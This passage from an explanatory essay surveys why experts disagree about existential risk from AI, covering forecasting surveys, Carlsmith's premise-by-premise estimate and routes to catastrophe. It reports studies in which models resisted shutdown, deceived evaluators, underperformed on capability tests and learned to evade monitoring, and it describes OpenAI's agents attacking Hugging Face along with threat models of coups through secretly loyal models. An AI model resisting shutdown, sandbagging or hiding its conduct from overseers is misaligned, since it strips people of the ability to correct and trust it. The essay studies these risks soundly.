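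The institute asked what evidence available by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best candidates was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points.

The sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of AI seeking power, or the development of lethal technologies, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment. Neither group expected economic effects or most advances in AI's abilities to change their minds much. By the sceptics' own standard, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 should be stronger evidence than another theoretical argument.

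*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to analyse arguments from Lex Fridman's podcast and reached a similar conclusion. Guests who disagreed about existential risk rarely disputed present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how quickly AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. The analysis covers only what guests said on one podcast, which may not include all the reasons for their views.

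The two camps in the institute's study also had different worldviews. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans had often wiped out less intelligent species, including large mammals on most continents. This group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

### Agreement that may be an echo

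The institute found that both camps would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. Learning from peers can be sensible, because a trusted colleague may have noticed something new. But if people follow one another, ten similar estimates may contain little more information than one. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that published medians will have the same effect, because later forecasters may start from them and make only small adjustments.

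Language models are a clear example of agreement that isn't independent. In November 2026, Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among the AI researchers who had answered the same question.

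The models learned from overlapping human writing, which probably included published surveys, and their developers then trained them further in how to respond. About 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, tended to give higher probabilities, but Kauk cautions that this doesn't show they understand the danger better. Experts are still deeply divided, but someone who got about 10% from each of five chatbots might think they agreed.

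## Why might people lose control of advanced AI?

Much of the fear of existential catastrophe comes from one argument. Companies will build AI agents that pursue goals, and training may give some of them goals that nobody intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no risk of shutdown. Tests may miss these unintended goals, competition may lead companies to use the agents anyway, and people may have too little time to correct the mistake.

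I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review* quotes a shorter version of the argument by the blogger Scott Alexander, who says that people's intelligence let them replace chimpanzees, so AI that becomes more intelligent than people may eventually replace them. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith finds this comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. He adds that people control much of how AI gets built, whereas chimpanzees had no part in designing humans.

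The argument that people might lose control of advanced AI only requires AI systems to have goals in a modest sense. A chess program has the goal of winning because it reliably picks moves that lead to a win, and picks different ones when its opponent blocks them. It can do this without feeling or wanting anything. Talking about an AI system's "goals" can still be misleading. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to calling agents "rogue" because the word treats software as a person and obscures other important issues.

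### Why companies build agents

A travel website lists flights and leaves the rest to the customer. An AI agent asked to get someone to New York by Friday would compare fares, buy a ticket, and rebook if the airline cancelled. Many people would pay more for the agent because it keeps working towards the goal when something gets in the way. The same persistence would be dangerous in an agent with the wrong goal.

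Agents can also handle increasingly long tasks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, cites a study finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months.

Society might instead get most of the benefits from specialised tools. One program could read a hospital's scans and another could schedule its patients, with neither making its own plans. Carlsmith took this possibility seriously in 2021, but it looks less likely now that companies sell general-purpose agents. People can still limit what each agent is allowed to do. A customer-service chatbot has far fewer opportunities to cause harm than an agent that can spend money and rent computers.

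### How training can produce the wrong goal

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing its goals into it line by line. As a result, they know what the system did in training but often don't know why.

Sometimes the score measures the wrong thing. A call centre that rewards staff for short calls may find them hanging up on customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 survey of the evidence, describes a similar result in AI, where feedback on answers made systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right without improving their accuracy.

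A system can also score well in training but learn the wrong goal. People's taste for sweet things helped their ancestors find ripe fruit, but now it also leads them to fizzy drinks. In another experiment in the safety report, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to go to that location, which had earned the same score during training as collecting the coin.

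Moving the coin around during training easily fixes that fault. This kind of fix is harder for an agent that works across a whole economy, because nobody can list in advance every situation it will meet. Carlsmith still thought it plausible that training strongly against visible attempts to gain power would help a lot. The resulting goals could be imperfect as long as they were safe in the situations the system actually encountered.

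### Why an ordinary goal could lead to conflict

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with different goals can need the same things to achieve them. A surgeon and a surfer want different things from life, but both can use money and both need to stay alive. Similarly, an AI agent with the goal of increasing a company's sales can't increase them after someone switches it off, so a shutdown is an obstacle to its goal even if it has no survival instinct.

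*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 mathematical result by Turner and colleagues. They showed that for most possible rewards, the optimal behavior for an agent that learns from rewards is to seek power by keeping many options open. But real agents don't behave optimally, and developers don't choose rewards at random. For example, an assistant whose only task is to arrange today's meetings has little use for a bank account or a second computer.

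Agents with long-term goals are more worrying, and companies have good reasons to want them. An agent that manages a factory for ten years would benefit from money, influence and continued operation throughout that time. Carlsmith compares losing control of such an agent with a nuclear accident. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but an agent could also actively resist people's efforts to regain control.

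### Why testing may miss the problem

An AI system that could recognise a test might behave well only during the test, so its results would reveal little about how it behaves elsewhere. The safety report found that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when told that high scores would lead to restrictions.

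A system would need a goal that extended beyond the test, something to gain from being in use, and the ability to hide its behaviour from people looking for it to fool its developers for long. Carlsmith was unsure how often all three would occur together. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release.

A system can be dangerous without deceiving anyone. Its developers may overestimate how well they can predict its behaviour, or know about a fault and release the system anyway. Attempts to remove deception can also backfire, because penalising models for evading oversight sometimes teaches them to evade the monitoring instead, according to the safety report.

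### Why companies might use it anyway

The safety report warns that an AI company may lose customers to a less careful rival if it delays a release for more testing. Governments face similar pressure if they think other countries are neglecting safety. Researchers call the extra cost or lost performance of making AI safe an *alignment tax*, and the higher it is, the stronger the temptation to avoid it.

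Companies also have strong reasons to be careful, including lawsuits, new regulation and the danger to their own staff. Carlsmith notes that people have held back from tempting technologies before. Nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors, and ethical objections have largely prevented human cloning.

These are good reasons to doubt that competition must end in disaster. However, a company that takes a reckless risk would suffer only a small part of the harm it could cause, and if one such company can cause a catastrophe, the others can't protect the world by being careful. Carlsmith cites climate change as evidence that countries may respond too slowly even when the danger is clear.

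### Why people might run out of time

People often make a dangerous technology safer by learning from accidents. Carlsmith expected early AI failures to lead to product recalls, laws and perhaps international agreements. This process could be too slow to keep up with AI that recursively improves itself.

Suppose a government needs two years to pass a law after a serious warning. If companies build a new generation of AI every year, the law arrives two generations later. If AI does most of the research and a generation takes two months, the law arrives twelve generations later and may regulate systems that nobody uses any more. Small leads would also matter more. A company three months ahead of its rivals would be a quarter of a generation ahead in the slow case and one and a half generations ahead in the fast one.

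Progress may not become that fast, because AI that designs better AI still needs chips, electricity and experiments. Carlsmith points out that a chip factory costs billions of dollars. But Amodei says AI has already begun to speed up its own development.

Carlsmith argues that even if AI improved gradually, serious failures could continue if nobody found a way to make it safe that was cheap enough for companies to adopt. Faster progress would raise the risk by leaving less time to find one.

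### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith, who then worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. He estimated the probability of each premise, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running total | Main reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build affordable AI that makes plans, understands how power works, and beats the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking | 65% | 65% | Progress may be too slow |
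| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | Specialised tools may do the work instead |
| 3. Making such AI safe is much harder than making a dangerous version that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Training and monitoring may work well enough |
| 4. Some of these systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% | Earlier, smaller failures may prompt people to act |
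| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | People may contain the damage |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | AI might create a good future without human control |

The result is about 5%. Carlsmith thought he should perhaps add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six premises.

The fifth premise covers the largest step, from one trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, to the disempowerment of humanity. AI systems would need to acquire things such as money, computers, automated factories or human helpers while people, probably with AI of their own, tried to stop them. Carlsmith gave this a 40% chance because a world that had already allowed so much damage would be dealing badly with the problem.

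Changing one or two of his estimates makes a large difference to the total:

| Change | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Premise 1 is certain | 8% |
| Premises 1 and 2 are certain | 10% |
| Premise 3 rises from 40% to 80% | 10% |
| Premise 1 is certain and premise 3 rises to 80% | 16% |
| Premise 5 falls from 40% to 10% | 1.3% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. He didn't explain why in the notes he added to his report. Faster AI progress could account for part of the increase, and after several more years of it, 65% for the first premise looks much too low. But even if he had become certain of the first two premises, the total would have been just under 10%. So he had probably also become more pessimistic about one of the later premises, or given more weight to disasters outside them. Faster progress could explain this too. In 2021 he had noted that fifty years was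 a long time to make progress on alignment, and researchers will have less time if powerful AI arrives sooner.

He never thought the figures were precise. Low and high guesses for each premise gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

### Can multiplying the steps mislead?

People rarely say they are 99% sure of anything about the future, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower its overall probability. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%. If someone makes the same argument in five steps and still gives each one 90%, the result is 59%.

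Carlsmith acknowledged this problem and two others. One is that people struggle to fully imagine the earlier premises having come true, so someone who had lived through $1 trillion of damage by AI might find the fifth premise much more likely than someone reading about it in a table. The other is that a catastrophe could happen even if a premise were false, for example if a laboratory built a dangerous agent out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

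He replied to critics in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a forum post about his work, that refusing to divide up a claim is also dangerous because it can hide how many things must happen for the claim to be true. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This only weakly supports his estimate, because he already knew the first answer and tried to make the two versions consistent.

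Another commenter on the same post objected that a 5% chance of disaster implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen, which seemed far too confident. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* similarly objected that Carlsmith had asked what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, when he could have asked what must go right for humanity to become safe.

Suppose safety depends on five safeguards that each have a 90% chance of working and fail independently. If one failure is enough for disaster, the risk is 41%. If disaster requires all five to fail, the risk is 1 in 100,000. People disagree about which case humanity's safeguards more closely resemble.

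Carlsmith also saw reasons he might be overestimating the risk. He thought such specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and he mostly discussed the subject with friends and colleagues who were already worried.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is far more likely than Carlsmith does. They argue that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). In Carlsmith's terms, they would set the last four premises close to 100% for such a system. Someone who kept his figures for the first two premises and gave each of the last four 95% would get an overall probability of 42%.

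The two arguments differ partly because they concern different systems. Carlsmith's AI only has to outperform the best people at some important tasks, so people might still be able to contain it, whereas the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is superhuman in general. A person could therefore agree with the book about superintelligence and still think Carlsmith's weaker systems pose much less risk.

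The description of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) compares a conflict with superintelligence to a game between a person and a modern chess program. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the superintelligence to win just as easily. The analogy explains why someone can predict that people would lose without predicting how. Unlike a chess player, though, people would start with a large material advantage, because they control nearly all the factories, power stations and weapons. That advantage may not be enough, since a strong chess program can beat a beginner even without its queen. The outcome would depend on how much more capable the AI is and how much power people have already handed over to it.

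Lawfare argues that the book leaves three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. The last question matters because weaker AI could help researchers solve alignment, or cause smaller disasters that persuade governments to act. But methods that work on weaker systems may fail on the first system able to take over, and people might not get a second attempt.

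### Bengio, Hinton and Christiano

Bengio argues that nobody can rule out catastrophe, which is a more modest claim than that catastrophe is the default outcome. At the launch of the UN panel's report in July 2026, he said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm as its abilities grew (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI). Uuk and colleagues summarise a 2025 paper in which he and others argued that training AI to maximise rewards could produce misaligned agents that try to preserve themselves. As a remedy, he favours AI that makes predictions but doesn't pursue goals of its own, though companies would still have to choose it over agents that may be more profitable.

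Hinton emphasises the gap in intelligence. He has said he knows of very few cases of something less intelligent controlling something more intelligent, the main one being a baby controlling its mother. He has suggested giving AI something like a mother's concern for her child. Evolution gave mothers that concern over millions of years, and nobody yet knows how to produce it reliably in a machine. But the example shows that superior intelligence doesn't have to lead to conflict.

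In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Christiano described a more gradual loss of control that would not require a single all-powerful machine. In his scenario, AI systems become very good at improving whatever people can measure, while those measurements become worse guides to what people want. For example, a police force could cut reported crime by discouraging people from reporting it. As AI runs more of society, people may find it harder to notice or correct such problems. Some systems may also learn to seek influence, and a crisis could then cause many of them to fail together.

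These three cases make weaker claims than Yudkowsky and Soares do, so they need less evidence and leave more room for success.

### What controlled experiments have found

Researchers have tested parts of the argument directly, by giving AI models a chance to deceive people or avoid shutdown in artificial settings.

**Shutdown.** Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer would shut down. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), they reported that several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes interfered with the shutdown to continue the task. Some did so up to 97% of the time even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The rates varied widely between models and with the wording of the instructions.

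Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had examined an earlier version of the experiment and found that the models they tested no longer resisted shutdown when the instructions made clear that allowing it mattered more than finishing the task. This suggests that the models were handling conflicting instructions badly rather than acting on a general drive to survive. The resistance is still worrying, because people will sometimes give unclear instructions to agents that control more important things than a set of maths problems. But clearer instructions can solve some of the problem.

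**Deception.** In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, trained models not to secretly break rules or withhold important information. On 26 tests that differed from the training, the rate of this behaviour in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because some of it may have come from the models suspecting that they were being tested. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. The safety report reprints samples from the study in which o3 considered whether a strange task was a test of its alignment.

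**Unintended behaviour.** Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, including some in favour of AI enslaving humans. The original model gave no harmful answers. The effect did not appear when the training examples included a harmless reason for the flawed code, such as a computer security class.

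This is strong evidence that narrow training can have broad effects that developers did not expect, but much weaker evidence of a hidden goal. The model behaved well most of the time, whereas an agent with a lasting goal of its own would have to pursue it across many different tasks. The model may instead have been imitating the kind of character who would write such code.

### How strong is the evidence as a whole?

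Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of AI abilities and behaviour that could contribute to loss of control. Three reviewers separately judged whether each study measured what it was supposed to, whether it covered the whole ability or behaviour, and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. They concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". The term describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean that loss of control is improbable.

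Deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, but critics can still argue that the models were repeating patterns the researchers' prompts encouraged. Two studies of whether AI can copy itself had conflicting results. No study scored highly on whether its results would apply in the real world.

The reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, but they still did not find strong evidence. Three of the paper's six authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, so their cautious conclusion is hard to dismiss as advocacy. However, the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Some dangerous abilities may also be impossible to test realistically because the test itself would cause the harm.

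The review rated situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, as "weakly implausible", while the safety report found that models regularly recognise tests. These findings can both be true because they concern different skills. Several of the tests in the review measure what a model knows about itself, and a model may answer correctly only because it memorised the answer in training. Recognising that a prompt looks like a test is probably easier, and it matters most to people who rely on test results.

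### How the official assessments changed in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, said in February that loss of control has three requirements: sufficient ability, a tendency to use it harmfully, and a setting that provides the opportunity. It concluded that current systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities but could not cause a loss of control. Agents failed reliably on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and could not complete key steps needed to copy themselves.

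Part of that assessment is already out of date. If the length of tasks that agents can complete kept doubling every four to seven months, by December they could handle tasks roughly three to six times as long as in February.

In July, the UN panel warned that there were no reliable methods of controlling highly autonomous AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) was more reassuring in August, stating that AI systems were still not capable enough to cause a loss of control. It treated experiments on shutdown resistance and self-copying as early evidence about separate abilities. It cited the February report for its conclusion about current systems, so it doesn't independently confirm that report's conclusion.

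The gravest of these assessments came in September, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes Bengio, the panel's co-chair, as saying that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed this had now occurred together outside a laboratory. He had told Transformer in February that several of his concerns had been purely theoretical until the previous year.

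The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat uncertainty as evidence that people would stay in control. It found that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, a problem they know how to fix. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do, because more capable agents may be able to understand future safeguards and plan around them.

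## What other routes to catastrophe do experts name?

AI could contribute to a catastrophe even if it always did what its users asked. People could use it to attack others or to seize power. Competition could push companies and governments into taking risks that none of them wants. People could also slowly lose influence as machines take over the work that makes people useful to employers and governments.

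### Biological and cyber attacks

Amodei lists biological weapons among his main fears, and Hassabis is also worried about misuse. Few people want to kill millions of others, and very few of those have the skill to do it, but AI could supply the skill. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person in a million would carry out a mass attack if they could. If only 10,000 people have the necessary expertise, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of them would attack. If AI gives 10 million people the same ability, about ten of them would carry out an attack.

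For an AI-assisted attack to end in catastrophe, the attacker would have to get hold of a capable model, get past its safeguards, and turn its help into a working attack before anyone could contain the damage. A biological attack also requires materials, which governments can restrict, and practical laboratory work, which police may notice. This is a good reason to doubt that better advice would lead directly to mass death, though that reason will weaken if AI gets better at guiding people through practical work.

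Cyberattacks need little except software and computers, but defenders can use AI too. Some LEAP panelists thought attackers would still gain more, because old computer systems and human behaviour are hard to fix. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, and to $70 billion if it is rapid. Panelists expected deception such as deepfakes to cause much of the increase. Losses on that scale would still be far less severe than an attack that shut down a country's power grid.

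80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, accepts in its guide *Extreme power concentration* that the risk of misuse would be much lower if only one company or government had the most dangerous AI capabilities. But that company or government would then have enormous power over everyone else.

### A small group seizing power

Overthrowing a government normally requires many people to help or at least stand aside, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could do the work of these people, so a very small group could take over even an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI projects. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes their warning that "a single person could have access to millions of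 superintelligent AI systems". It also quotes Bengio, who thinks a few people controlling superhuman AI would have more power than anyone in history.

80,000 Hours describes three ways in which plotters might gain control of an army's AI systems:

- **Through the chain of command:** a government trains the systems to obey its leader even when the leader breaks the law.
- **Through secret loyalties:** insiders at an AI company train a model to serve them while it appears to work normally. If that model helps to build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on.
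- **Through hacking:** a company or country with much better cyber abilities takes over the systems or disables them.

The plotters might not need a large force. In several past coups, a few battalions took power after persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

A company or country could also become dominant by growing faster than everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a small lead could become a large one, even if the leader and its rival follow the same growth path. If both economies double every year and one is a year ahead, it stays twice as large. But if growth accelerates, so that an economy doubles in the first year, triples in the second and quadruples in the third, the leader is soon three times as large, then four times.

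*AI-Enabled Coups* describes a sudden takeover, but Hadshar also describes one that voters might hardly notice. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she imagines elections continuing and people getting richer while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and shape what everyone believes.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from concentrated power must explain how that power becomes harmful and why the usual remedies fail. 80,000 Hours answers that automation would weaken many of those remedies. Workers can't force concessions by striking if nobody needs their labour, and a dictator's death might not end a regime if AI systems kept enforcing the dictator's wishes.

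That answer is convincing for a society that has automated nearly everything, including its army, but much less convincing for one that still depends on people. Today's politicians, courts and companies would also have strong reasons to resist newcomers. As 80,000 Hours acknowledges, a group that seized one government might still be far from controlling the world.

The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, surveyed 350 experts and found them sharply divided over whether the best AI will stay in a few hands. It says they disagree because some expect the most advanced models to stay too expensive for most developers, while others expect technical breakthroughs to make them smaller and cheaper. The experts agreed more about the economic gains, which 68% expected to go mainly to advanced economies or a few private companies and individuals.

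### Could more democracies become authoritarian?

LEAP's ninth survey asked experts how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia already are. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight (the US, Germany, Japan, the UK, India, France, Italy and Canada) will be too. The median expert gives a 5% chance that at least three will.

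The survey uses the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores countries out of ten. Democracies score above six and authoritarian regimes below four, according to The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025* (2026), so a democracy would have to lose more than two points to become authoritarian. Such a large fall would be a sharp break with recent experience. According to Democracy Without Borders, seven countries changed category in 2025, five of them in a democratic direction, and the index showed that full democracies were highly stable.

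Panelists who expected more authoritarian states argued that AI would improve tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. But the published results don't show how much of the 25% risk comes from AI. When the institute asked without assuming rapid progress, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states to stay at about two. An expert could expect two and still see a considerable chance of four. Countries can also become democratic again, so a forecast of authoritarian rule in 2040 is not a forecast of permanent disempowerment.

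### Competition that weakens safety

Competition can make every other danger worse. A company in a hurry may test its models less, protect them poorly against theft, or give them more freedom than it would like. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes this as a collective-action problem, because a company that slows down bears the full burden while everyone shares the benefit. Competition may also lead companies to press governments for weaker rules. Developers and regulators could then become less careful at the same time, when each should be making up for the other's mistakes.

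Armed forces face similar pressure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will conclude that AI systems are faster and possibly cheaper than human operators, and that not using them would be irresponsible. As the systems took over more decisions, military operations would become too complex for anyone to supervise properly.

People would then have fewer chances to stop a mistake. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. An automated system might have treated the warning as genuine.

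But rivals also share an interest in avoiding disaster. The arms-control paper suggests that each country may be safer if people remain in charge of its enemies' weapons as well as its own. Agreements on nuclear weapons show that hostile governments can accept limits. AI may be harder to limit, because inspectors can count missiles but can't easily tell how many decisions an army has handed over to software.

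80,000 Hours accepts that a single dominant developer could be more careful because it would have no rival to race against. Before then, however, the prospect of dominance could lead companies and countries to take greater risks, either to become the dominant developer or to avoid losing to it.

### A gradual loss of human influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI system tries to take control. One co-author, David Krueger, proposed the single-sentence format of the 2023 extinction statement.

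The argument's premise is that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to function. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also simply because others need their work. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, people lose the second kind of influence and the first weakens.

- **The economy.** About 60% of US output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. People who lose their wages also lose much of their influence over what companies produce. Wages might rise for a time before they collapse, so the early signs could be misleading.
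- **Government.** States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which gives even dictators a reason to keep their citizens educated and reasonably content. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have much less reason to do so.
- **Culture.** An ideology that badly harms its followers tends to die out with them. AI systems could go on spreading harmful ideas even if those ideas ruined every community that adopted them.

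Losses in one area make losses in others harder to resist. Voters might try to protect jobs by law, but companies that profit from automation could use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Businesses that kept close human oversight would lose customers to competitors that didn't.

In the milder outcome, people become richer but have less and less say in what happens. Someone who judged AI only by economic growth could mistake this loss of influence for success. In the more severe outcome, businesses run by AI outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

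*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, says workers will probably compete with colleagues who use AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If those colleagues let the AI make the judgments and win because they are faster, important work could stop reflecting human values while people are still officially doing it.

Making each AI system obey its owner would not solve this problem, because obedient systems could still replace workers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the protection would have to come later, from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people who lose their jobs can still meet their basic needs.

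People may resist disempowerment. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that these scenarios include the processes that worsen disempowerment but omit those that would slow it. Workers organise, voters change governments, and societies sometimes reject technologies they could have used. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door that people may choose not to walk through.

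Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They say people might not notice what was happening and work together to stop it. One reason is that AI could make cooperation harder, for example by giving governments more influence over what citizens believe. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

Jedlička's objection makes a smooth, unopposed decline unlikely. Tens of thousands of people have already signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. But resistance can fail or come too late, and Jedlička thinks the most serious disruption could come from social conflict over advanced AI before it arrives.

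### How likely 272 experts thought these harms were

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, quantifies these dangers. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed every round.

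The study covered 24 risks, and experts rated only those they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause in the five years to September 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

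The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for five of the risks, first if companies and governments take no new safety measures, and then if they take practical, cost-effective ones.

| Risk | No new measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
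| Concentration of power and wealth | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe AI | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Five of those stayed above 10% with practical measures: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 risks remained at 5% or more even with those measures.

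The exact ranking means little because the margins of error overlap considerably, running from 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and from 12.0% to 21.6% for competition. Experts expected safety measures to cut the risk from competition by more than half, but the risk from concentrated power by much less. One wrote that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which makes the concentration hard to reverse by technical means.

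These percentages are not comparable with p(doom), because an AI failure as expensive as Hurricane Katrina, which cost well over $100 billion, would count as catastrophic even if nobody died. The categories are also very broad. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a government using autonomous weapons and a lone criminal using a chatbot, so two experts who gave it the same probability may have had different events in mind.

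The risks can't be added up either, because the categories overlap. An AI model that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a race between companies could have led to its release. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and none affected the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The researchers didn't ask for an overall probability and warn against inferring a high one.

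The participants may also have been more worried than most. They were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward, and they rated the dangers closest to their own work. Forecasters in tournaments that defined catastrophe much more strictly gave probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, according to the study. The different definitions could explain much of the gap between those figures and the study's. An expert could, without contradiction, give a 20% chance of a catastrophic cyberattack by 2030 and have a p(doom) of 1%.

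## Why do sceptics reject predictions of catastrophe?

Some sceptics think AI is too limited to threaten humanity. Others expect it to become very capable but doubt that catastrophe would follow. Recent progress in AI has badly weakened the first argument, though much of the second still holds.

### Arguments that needed AI to be weak

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors described language models as programs that string likely words together without understanding their meaning. If such programs can only imitate, they are unlikely to outwit people. In 2024 LeCun wrote that researchers needed the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before worrying about how to control systems smarter than people.

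Doubts about what AI systems can do are now hard to maintain. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that AI systems have found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software this year. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's Claude model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Philosophers can still ask whether such systems understand anything, but the answer matters little for safety, because an agent that finds a flaw in a bank's software can exploit it either way.

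Bender (2026) also objects, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, because it covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match photographs of faces and write text. This objection doesn't depend on what AI can do, and it is a good reason not to treat a success in one of these areas as evidence about the others. But the fear of losing control is about agents that pursue goals, which people can describe without using the word "AI".

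Williams is sceptical that AI will transform the world within a few years. He argues that responsible sceptics should accept how fast AI is improving and direct their doubts at what happens next.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who criticised the use of risk estimates in policy, set out the best-known position of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades while people remain in control.

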